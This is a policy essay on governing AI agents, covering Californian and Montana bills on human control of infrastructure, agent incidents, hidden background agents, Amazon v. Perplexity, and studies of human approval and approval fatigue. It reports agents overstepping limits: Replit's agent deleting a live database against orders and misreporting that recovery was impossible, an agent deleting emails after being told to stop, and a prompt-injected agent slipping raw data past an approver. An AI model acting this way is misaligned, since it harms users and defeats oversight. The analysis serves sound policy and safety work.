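American states have tried to go further, with mixed results. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the government's power to limit people's use of computing. It also requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that wholly or partly controls an infrastructure facility to develop a risk management policy that considers recognised standards. The deployer writes this policy after deploying the system, so the law doesn't prohibit deployment without one.

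State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a more ambitious bill, California's SB 833, in February 2025. It began as a short statement of intent to stop AI from making or executing plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight. The later text applied to state agencies that use AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. It required a person to monitor the system in real time and approve any action before it took effect.

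Lawmakers softened the approval rule as the bill advanced. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an agency's oversight staff could replace prior approval with periodic reviews if they found that requiring approval would substantially disrupt the system. The committee saw this as necessary flexibility, but it also let an agency's own employees decide whether the bill's strictest requirement applied to the agency. The bill did not cover privately owned utilities, which supply most of California's electricity.

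Supporters argued that oversight would cost little compared with a disaster. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote that "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Technology companies mostly objected to a separate duty to report AI incidents, because the reports might expose trade secrets and help attackers. McNerney removed that duty, and the committee then passed the bill by 15 votes to none.

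CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) reproduces an estimate that the bill might still cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need $4.6 million in the first year, including six new positions. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in June 2025, but the Assembly's appropriations committee put it on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills for a later decision. On 13 August 2026, after the bill's 1 July start date for oversight had passed, the committee held it there for good.

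By then McNerney had tried again with SB 1011, which covered electricity and gas utilities. The original version, from February 2026, was the closest thing in either state to a ban on unsupervised control. It would have required a safety plan filed with the regulator and 18 months of trials in which a person approved every change. After the trials, a person would still have had to approve every output of a high-risk system, and a licensed engineer would have had to approve every engineering decision. The trials and safety plan were conditions a utility could meet, but the rule requiring approval after the trials would effectively have prohibited high-risk systems from ever acting by themselves.

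The bill's definition of an automated system was broad enough to include equipment with no AI in it. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications warned in *SB 1011* (2026) that the bill would cover automatic reclosers, which cut the power when they sense a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary. It would also cover valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. Requiring approval for each of these actions could cause the fires and injuries that the equipment is meant to prevent. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill "a de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at public utilities.

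McNerney accepted a rewrite that told the California Public Utilities Commission to set standards by January 2028 for utilities' use of AI, and allowed the commission to prohibit a model that would harm safe, reliable and affordable service. The original text required a utility to complete the trials before using a system. The rewrite shifted the burden of proof to the commission, since a utility could use a model unless the commission found a problem.

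The rewrite set stricter standards for human approval. The version described in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) required reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and the authority to reject an output without being penalized. Utilities also had to show that understaffing would not reduce the review to a formality. Under that test, a utility would have struggled to justify having one operator handle forty sites and seven simultaneous alarms.

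Labour unions sponsored the bill, partly to protect jobs, which helps explain why it combined rules on control with rules on retraining and layoffs. The unions also argued that even small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could lead to wildfires or gas leaks. Their interest in jobs doesn't refute that argument.

In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, argued that the new definition of AI still covered decades-old systems for managing outages and power plants. This objection is weaker than the one against the original text, because the new definition required a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and a recloser with fixed rules arguably doesn't do that. Opponents also doubted that the commission was equipped to regulate AI, and publicly owned utilities objected to following standards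 from a body that does not normally govern them.

The bill passed three committees, but the full Senate never voted on it. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). The two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters of either measure would need a new bill.

### Incidents so far

The best-documented cases of AI agents damaging live systems come from cloud computing and software development, not from power or water. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then incorrectly reported that he could not restore the data. Replit responded in part by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects live data even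 when an agent does not follow instructions.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 had followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let the agent act without intervening, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in part of mainland China.

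Both accounts can be largely true. If an engineer gave the agent more access than intended and no other control stopped it, the deployment was a forbidden one. Amazon's explanation is a good reason not to cite the outage as proof that AI is unusually reckless, but it doesn't justify giving an agent that much access.

Automated systems in transport have caused physical harm, though these cases involve driving software rather than agents built on language models. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The designers had chosen pulling over as the safe response to a collision, which it normally is, but it failed here because the software had assessed the situation incorrectly. Nobody outside the car could have intervened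 in those few seconds.

These incidents show that agents can misuse broad access and that automatic safety manoeuvres can go wrong, but not how often an AI agent would fail in a control room. Few cases have been documented in power and water, but this is weak evidence of safety, because few utilities have given language-model agents direct control and those that have problems may not publish them. The reporting duty that McNerney dropped from SB 833 would have helped to document such problems, at least for California's state agencies.

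### When the person is too slow

Critics of human control can point to worse accidents than any of these. In September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. Federal investigators found that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have reduced the damage. If a rule made an automatic valve wait for a person's approval, the delay could kill people, so the utilities had a serious argument against the first version of SB 1011.

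The blackout of August 2003 provides evidence both for and against automatic control. A software fault silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that their grid was failing. Investigators concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron in time would probably have prevented the wider collapse. But some automatic relays made the blackout worse by disconnecting lines that were overloaded but not faulty, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Once the collapse spread beyond Ohio, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power within minutes.

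The case for fast automation is strongest when the task is narrow. A gas valve that closes when the pressure drops has one possible action, and engineers can work out the consequences of an unnecessary closure before they install it. An agent that may use any command on a control network has too many possible actions for anyone to work out the consequences in advance. San Bruno is therefore a good reason to install automatic valves, but not to put a language model in charge of the pipeline.

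Most emergency tasks that need an immediate response require little judgement, so simple devices can do them. Tasks that need more judgement, such as planning how to restore power after a storm, usually leave time for a person to approve each step. The hardest cases for a prohibition need both speed and judgement, as when a grid operator has two minutes to choose among hundreds of ways to reroute power around a failing line. AI could rank the options for a person to choose from, or act alone within a list that engineers have tested in advance. AI controllers have already run cooling systems and a chemical plant autonomously, so a permanent ban on every such use would be difficult to justify. Until an operator can show that the AI chooses well in such emergencies, restricting it to the tested list is safer because this limits the harm from a wrong choice.

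## When is a background agent hidden, and which rules forbid it?

A background agent is an AI agent that works without an open window on anyone's screen. Many ordinary programs work this way, such as those that back up files or install phone updates overnight. A background agent is hidden if someone entitled to know about it doesn't know it is running, and so can't supervise it.

### Hidden from whom?

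The user has the strongest claim to know about a background agent, because it acts in the user's name and often with the user's passwords. The device may belong to someone else, such as a parent, a library or an employer, and an agent on it can expose the owner's data and network. An employer also has a claim when an employee runs an agent on a private laptop and lets it read company email.

The claim of the website or person at the other end to know that they are dealing with an agent is more disputed. A supplier's clerk who spends half an hour haggling by email with the office assistant would probably want to know that no human is writing the replies. A shop that receives an ordinary paid order may lose nothing by not knowing, and customers have never had to tell a shop who helped them choose. Websites have reasons to care, since automated visitors can try stolen passwords or copy whole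 catalogues. Websites can also use the information to turn competitors away.

### A test with four parts

Four questions help to decide whether an agent is hidden from a particular person:

1. **Knowledge at installation.** Did the person learn, before the agent first acted, that it was there and what it could do?
2. **A visible sign.** Can the person see that the agent is running, for example from an icon or a regular message?
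3. **A record.** Can the person find out afterwards what the agent did?
4. **An off switch.** Can the person stop the agent and anything it has started?

An agent that fails the first two is clearly hidden. Passing the first is not enough, because people forget what they installed two years ago. Without a record, the person knows about the agent but not what it has done. A broken off switch mainly limits the person's control, but it also hides the agent if the screen shows it as off while the agent is still running.

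| Case | Knowledge at installation | Visible sign | Record | Off switch | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant on a timer | Yes | A morning summary | Sent mail | Yes | Perhaps the recipients |
| Agent added by a software update | Only if the update asks | Varies | Varies | Varies | The user, until he or she notices |
| Sub-agent started by another agent | Only of the main agent | Usually none | Only if the main agent keeps one | Only if it stops both | The user, in part |
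| Employee's unapproved agent | Employee only | Employee only | Employee only | Employee only | The employer |
| Agent disclosed only in the terms of service | On paper | Varies | Varies | Varies | Most users |

The sub-agent is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find a cheaper electricity contract. The assistant starts a second agent, which enters the manager's phone number on ten price comparison sites and keeps checking their offers for weeks. The manager chooses a contract and closes the assistant, but the second agent keeps running. The manager agreed to everything they knew about, and nobody intended to conceal anything.

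### The silent installation of OpenClaw

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw was installed on computers whose owners had not asked for it. People usually run OpenClaw on their own computers, and it can do many kinds of tasks if they give it access to files, accounts and passwords. Chinese authorities have warned some institutions against installing it.

OpenClaw reached computers through Cline, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. Programmers install Cline's command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a compromised publishing credential to upload a false update, version 2.3.0. OSV's security advisory *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) says the attacker added a single instruction that made npm install the latest version of OpenClaw system-wide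 right after installing Cline. The rest of the package was unchanged, so Cline itself gave users no reason to be suspicious.

The false update stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected, and that Microsoft's security staff saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. StepSecurity, a security company, counted about 4,000 downloads of the false version. Probably fewer people were affected, since automated systems download packages too. Cline revoked the credential, released a clean version and changed how it publishes updates.

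The damage seems to have been small, because the added instruction installed OpenClaw but did not start it. An agent that never runs is not yet a hidden background agent, but the incident shows how easily one could get onto a computer. The advisory describes OpenClaw as "non-malicious", so a scanner looking for malicious code would probably not have flagged it. Updating Cline would not have removed it, because npm had installed it as a separate program.

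### Access without permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. Among other things, it prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The clearest offence in the case is probably the use of Cline's credential to publish the false update, which the attacker had no permission to do. An offence involving the programmers' own computers would be harder to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show that the attacker obtained information from them or intentionally damaged them, and installing a legitimate program that never runs may do neither.

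The CFAA is even less useful against an employee's unapproved agent. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. By the same reasoning, an employee who lets an agent read files that the employee is allowed to open probably does not break this law, even if company policy forbids it. The employer can still rely on the employment contract, block the software, or use a registry of approved agents to look for unapproved ones.

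### Consent on the device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or reads information already there, to give the user clear and comprehensive information and then get their consent. Consent isn't required for transmitting a communication or for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user explicitly requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal.

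The scheduled email assistant should fall under the second exception, since the user asked for exactly that service. But if an update adds an agent to a word processor and the agent starts reading documents that the user never asked it to read, its maker needs consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, and silence does not count either. A sub-agent probably shares the main agent's exception while its work is necessary for the task, but weeks of price checks after the manager has signed a contract are much harder to justify.

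The rule has two large gaps. First, it covers only the device, so an agent that runs entirely on a provider's servers and uses files already stored there may fall outside it. Data protection law still requires the provider to tell people how it uses their personal data, but that law does not cover non-personal data such as a company's price lists. Second, the rule accepts consent from the "subscriber or user", so an employee who installs an agent on a company laptop can arguably consent even if the company doesn't know about the agent.

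### Disclosure in the small print

Consumer law works best against an agent that is disclosed only in the terms of service. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business that misleads reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. In 2009 it accused the retailer Sears of doing this with tracking software. Sears had paid customers $10 to install a program that it said would follow their "online browsing". The program also recorded the contents of secure sessions, including bank statements and prescription records. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only deep in a long licence agreement.

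The FTC treated that disclosure as inadequate. Sears settled, agreed to destroy the data and promised clear notice outside the licence agreement. A company that mentioned a background agent only in paragraph 40 of its terms would risk a similar complaint, especially if the agent could read email or spend money. Because Sears settled, no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The commission also has to choose which cases to bring. EU law similarly prohibits traders from hiding important information from consumers or presenting it unclearly. The company that owns the office building is not a consumer, so it would have to rely mostly on its contract.

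### Telling workers and correspondents

The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. An agent that assigns tasks based on employees' behaviour would normally be high-risk, but one that sorts the post would not. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one does not apply yet. It also does not require an employee to tell the employer about an agent.

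Article 50 of the Act already requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The office assistant's provider therefore has this duty towards the supplier's clerk. But the article protects only human beings, and an agent that orders a chair from an online shop normally deals only with the shop's computers. The best-known lawsuit about AI agents is about whether an agent has to identify itself to those computers.

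### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not operate in the Amazon store. A browser normally identifies itself to each website with a label called the user-agent string. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

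Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of intruding "covertly" and of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon's complaint called the conduct trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick", and that Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

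In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, found the question close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August.

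The decision depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers return instructions for the next step, and the browser carries it out.

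The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges held that this word means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Since Perplexity's servers also never contact Amazon's, the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct were hacking, its users might be criminals too. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Californian claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

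On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the lower court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The appeals court limited its ruling to the facts before it, so evidence that Perplexity's servers did contact Amazon's could change the result.

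The judges ruled only that, on these facts, Amazon probably cannot use hacking law to keep Perplexity out. They did not decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to the customers who use the agents. So if anyone has broken a promise to identify the agent, it may be the shopper.

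Contract claims can still be powerful. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important ruling under the CFAA, but a court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that everyday browsing could expose people to serious legal liability if they don't first check each website's rules.

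The ruling may also encourage developers to make agents harder to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. The advice is legally sensible, but an agent that works through the user's browser is harder to distinguish from the user.

### Who gains from a duty to identify?

Perplexity's main argument is that once a website can recognise an agent, it can block it, and Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant to promote. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). After the ruling, the company promised to keep fighting for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* in Shepparton News.

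Others support this position without sharing Perplexity's commercial interest. The digital rights group EFF thinks the court was right to treat users as the tool's operators. Civil liberties organisations warned in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalism and research in the public interest. Reporters and researchers often study websites with automated tools, which a website under investigation would have an obvious reason to block. The appeals court wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

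Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In September 2026 it applied the same policy to Muse, Meta's AI assistant, as *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

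Constantin writes that Amazon also objects to agents bypassing the personalised recommendations on its pages. This supports Perplexity's account of Amazon's motives, since a shopper may be glad to avoid those recommendations. The objection about passwords is more serious, because if an agent stores them badly and they are stolen, both the customer and the shop could suffer.

A rule could require agents to identify themselves while forbidding large platforms to exclude them merely for competing. An agent might also declare only that it is automated and acts for a real customer, without naming its maker. That would help a shop detect fraud but make it harder to single out one company's product. But the shop could still block every agent except its own, so a duty to identify would protect shoppers' choice only if another rule limited blocking. Without such a rule, Perplexity has a reasonable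 case against a general duty to identify.

### The Doubao phone

The case for identification is stronger for the Nubia M153, a Chinese smartphone that ByteDance and ZTE released in December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into its operating system. The agent can see the screen in any app, and can tap or click as if it were the user. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, reports that critics called it a burglar with "god's fingertips".

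Banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which created a risk of fraud. A bank's security depends partly on recognising unusual behaviour, and an agent may behave unusually even when it is doing what its owner wants. If criminals take control of the agent, their payments come from the owner's phone and account. Within days, many large apps blocked the phone, including the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay and WeChat, China's main messaging app. WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls. ByteDance soon suspended the agent's use in banking and payment apps.

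Defenders of the phone saw the dispute as commercial. ByteDance competes for users with Tencent, which owns WeChat, and with Alibaba, which owns Taobao. An agent that can use every app from outside makes each app less important. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Both explanations can be true, as with Amazon. But the banks' complaint is more convincing, because a bank that cannot recognise an agent cannot tell whether its customer approved a payment, and may have to bear the loss.

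The agent was not hidden from buyers under the four-part test, since they had chosen the phone because of it. Some of what it did with their data was less clear to them. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found that a bank balance visible on the phone also appeared on other devices logged into Doubao. But the agent was hidden from people who had never bought the phone. Anyone who sent the owner a private message might have had it read by an agent they did not know about, and the owner's consent does not cover them.

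### How many agents disclose themselves?

Doubao's developers at least advertised the agent. Sacks describes a study by Nanfang, a Chinese research institute, of six smartphones whose AI agents switched on accessibility services without notifying users. These services exist to help people with disabilities operate a phone, and they let the agents read bank card passwords and chat logs and then tap or swipe. Some phones switched the services off once a task was done, but others switched them on to order a taxi and left them on. Six phones are too few for a general estimate, and the study concerns what the agents could see, which may be more than their makers collected. Still, it is good evidence that people who buy a phone with an agent aren't necessarily told when the agent has access to the screen.

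The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no documented practice for most of them of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Some of these agents may disclose this without documentation, so the index cannot show what share of agents conceal themselves. But a website that relied on developers' published documents to recognise agents would miss many of them.

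### What none of the rules cover

Most of these laws address only the first of the four questions, whether people knew about the agent at the start. Far fewer require a continuing sign, a record or an off switch. Data protection law lets people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which helps when the agent depends on that consent to use personal data. The AI Act's requirements for keeping logs and being able to stop a system cover only high-risk AI and do not yet apply. If an update removes an agent's icon a year after the user agreed to the agent, the user may have to argue that the change was deceptive, because no general rule requires the icon.

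No rule specifically requires an agent's provider to tell the user about each sub-agent or to make the main off switch stop them all. China's Implementation Opinions come closest because they include a user's right to know about an agent's autonomous actions, but they are policy and do not define that right in detail.

Device owners and websites have even less protection. No general law in the EU or the United States gives a laptop's owner the right to know about an agent that its user has knowingly installed, or requires a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop's website. The owner can block new software on the laptop, and the shop can write terms of service and try to detect automated visitors. People whose messages an agent reads on someone else's phone can't do any of this. If the phone's owner uses the agent for purely private purposes, EU data protection law does not apply to the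 owner, though it can still apply to the company that runs the agent.

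## Does human approval make a forbidden deployment safe?

Lawmakers and security agencies often relax a prohibition if a person approves or supervises the AI's actions. In the EU, for example, a bank may send most electronic payments once the payer has approved them, and the AI Act's human oversight article requires that people be able to monitor and stop high-risk systems. Such an exception protects people only if the person approving or supervising usually notices when something is wrong.

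*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) questioned whether human oversight makes algorithms safe before AI agents came into wide use. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found two flaws in these policies. Most research suggested that people could not do the checking the policies relied on, and the promise of checking made it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

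Those algorithms mostly advised judges, police officers and social workers on one case at a time. An AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people handle so many requests.

### What an approver needs

Human approval means that a person must accept an action before it takes effect. Suppose an office building's AI assistant asks the manager to approve a payment of €4,800 to a roofing company. The manager needs time to check the request and enough information, such as the invoice, the original quote and the company's usual account number. The manager also has to know roughly what a roof repair costs. Even a careful manager will sometimes be wrong, so there should be a way to undo the decision. For example, the bank could hold the first payment to any new payee for a day.

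The manager must also be free to refuse. The rewritten version of SB 1011, the failed Californian bill on AI in utilities, would have required more than formal authority to refuse, ruling out workflows, performance targets and operational pressure that make refusal impractical. Even small obstacles matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that allows a manager to approve a payment with one tap but requires a written reason for refusing it will therefore probably let more bad payments through.

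Information is the hardest of these conditions to meet with an agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

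### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

A person can approve each action, approve a plan that the agent then carries out, or watch the agent work with the power to stop it. Specialists often say that a person who approves each decision is "in the loop" and one who watches is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall performance. These people may notice that an agent's results are getting worse, but they don't follow individual actions closely enough to stop a particular payment.

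Users seem to think harder about plans than about single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests to take an action. The difference doesn't show that users catch more mistakes in plans, since they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

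An approved plan also gives little protection if the agent can depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The signed mandates in Google's payment protocol are a better model because software checks the final purchase against the conditions the user approved.

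Human supervision works only if the person watching can stop the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A stop command in a chat, like a spending limit in a prompt, works only if the model follows it, so a reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's access.

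As they gain experience, many users shift from approving the agent's actions to watching it work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small.

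### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

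People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than that. Green found both kinds of error in public services. Police in London thought that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were, while American judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants. Wrongly refusing an agent's action can be as harmful as wrongly approving one, for example if the refusal keeps a gas valve open during a leak.

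### What happens when people review agents

Anthropic says that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the requests, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

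Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated alternative the default.

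Other experiments have found higher but still worrying rates. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. Participants shown a conventional request with a short description approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 per cent. Participants approved 24.2 per cent with a fourth display, which contained the same facts as the log but linked them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices. The improvement over the log might be due to chance, but the experiment is good evidence that approvers need more than the request itself.

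Yan tested people who did not work in software, using everyday tasks instead of code. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved those seven 40 per cent of the time. The one they approved most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the figure is still 32 per cent. About a third of the group let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions or buy a $25 lounge pass.

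Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than one with fully random assignment. Participants reported having a lot of control whichever method they used.

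Confidence is also a poor guide to whether code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers found 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, though these were small groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

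Better displays can make people more confident in an agent's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the older display were.

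### Ten thousand actions a day

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each, the reviews take about 83 hours a day, more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts without a break. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took longer than that with the two displays that included the history, at 33 to 39 seconds, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional request.

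If ten of each day's actions are harmful and the reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, two get through. None of the experiments on agents found a catch rate that high.

| Catch rate | Share caught | Harmful actions that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 80% | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 75.8% | 2.4 |
| Yan, approval of each action | 59.7% | 4.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional request | 45.0% | 5.5 |
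| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 8.6 |

These rates measure different kinds of mistake, so the table shows their range but does not rank the methods. Reviewers also refuse legitimate actions. Participants using Hossain and colleagues' best display refused 14.2 per cent of them, which would be about 1,400 a day here. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who see one harmful action in a thousand are likely to be less suspicious. They might therefore also catch fewer of the harmful actions.

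The obvious remedy is to review only the riskiest 2 per cent. That leaves 200 actions, which take an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. But the result now depends on the sorting. If a share s of the harmful actions is among those 200, and reviewers catch a share c of what they see, the number that get through is

10 × (1 − s × c).

If c is 80 per cent, 2.8 harmful actions get through when the sorting finds nine of the ten, and 6 get through when it finds only five. Sorting can fail in cases like the invoice file, where an email to an approved auditor looks like a low-risk action.

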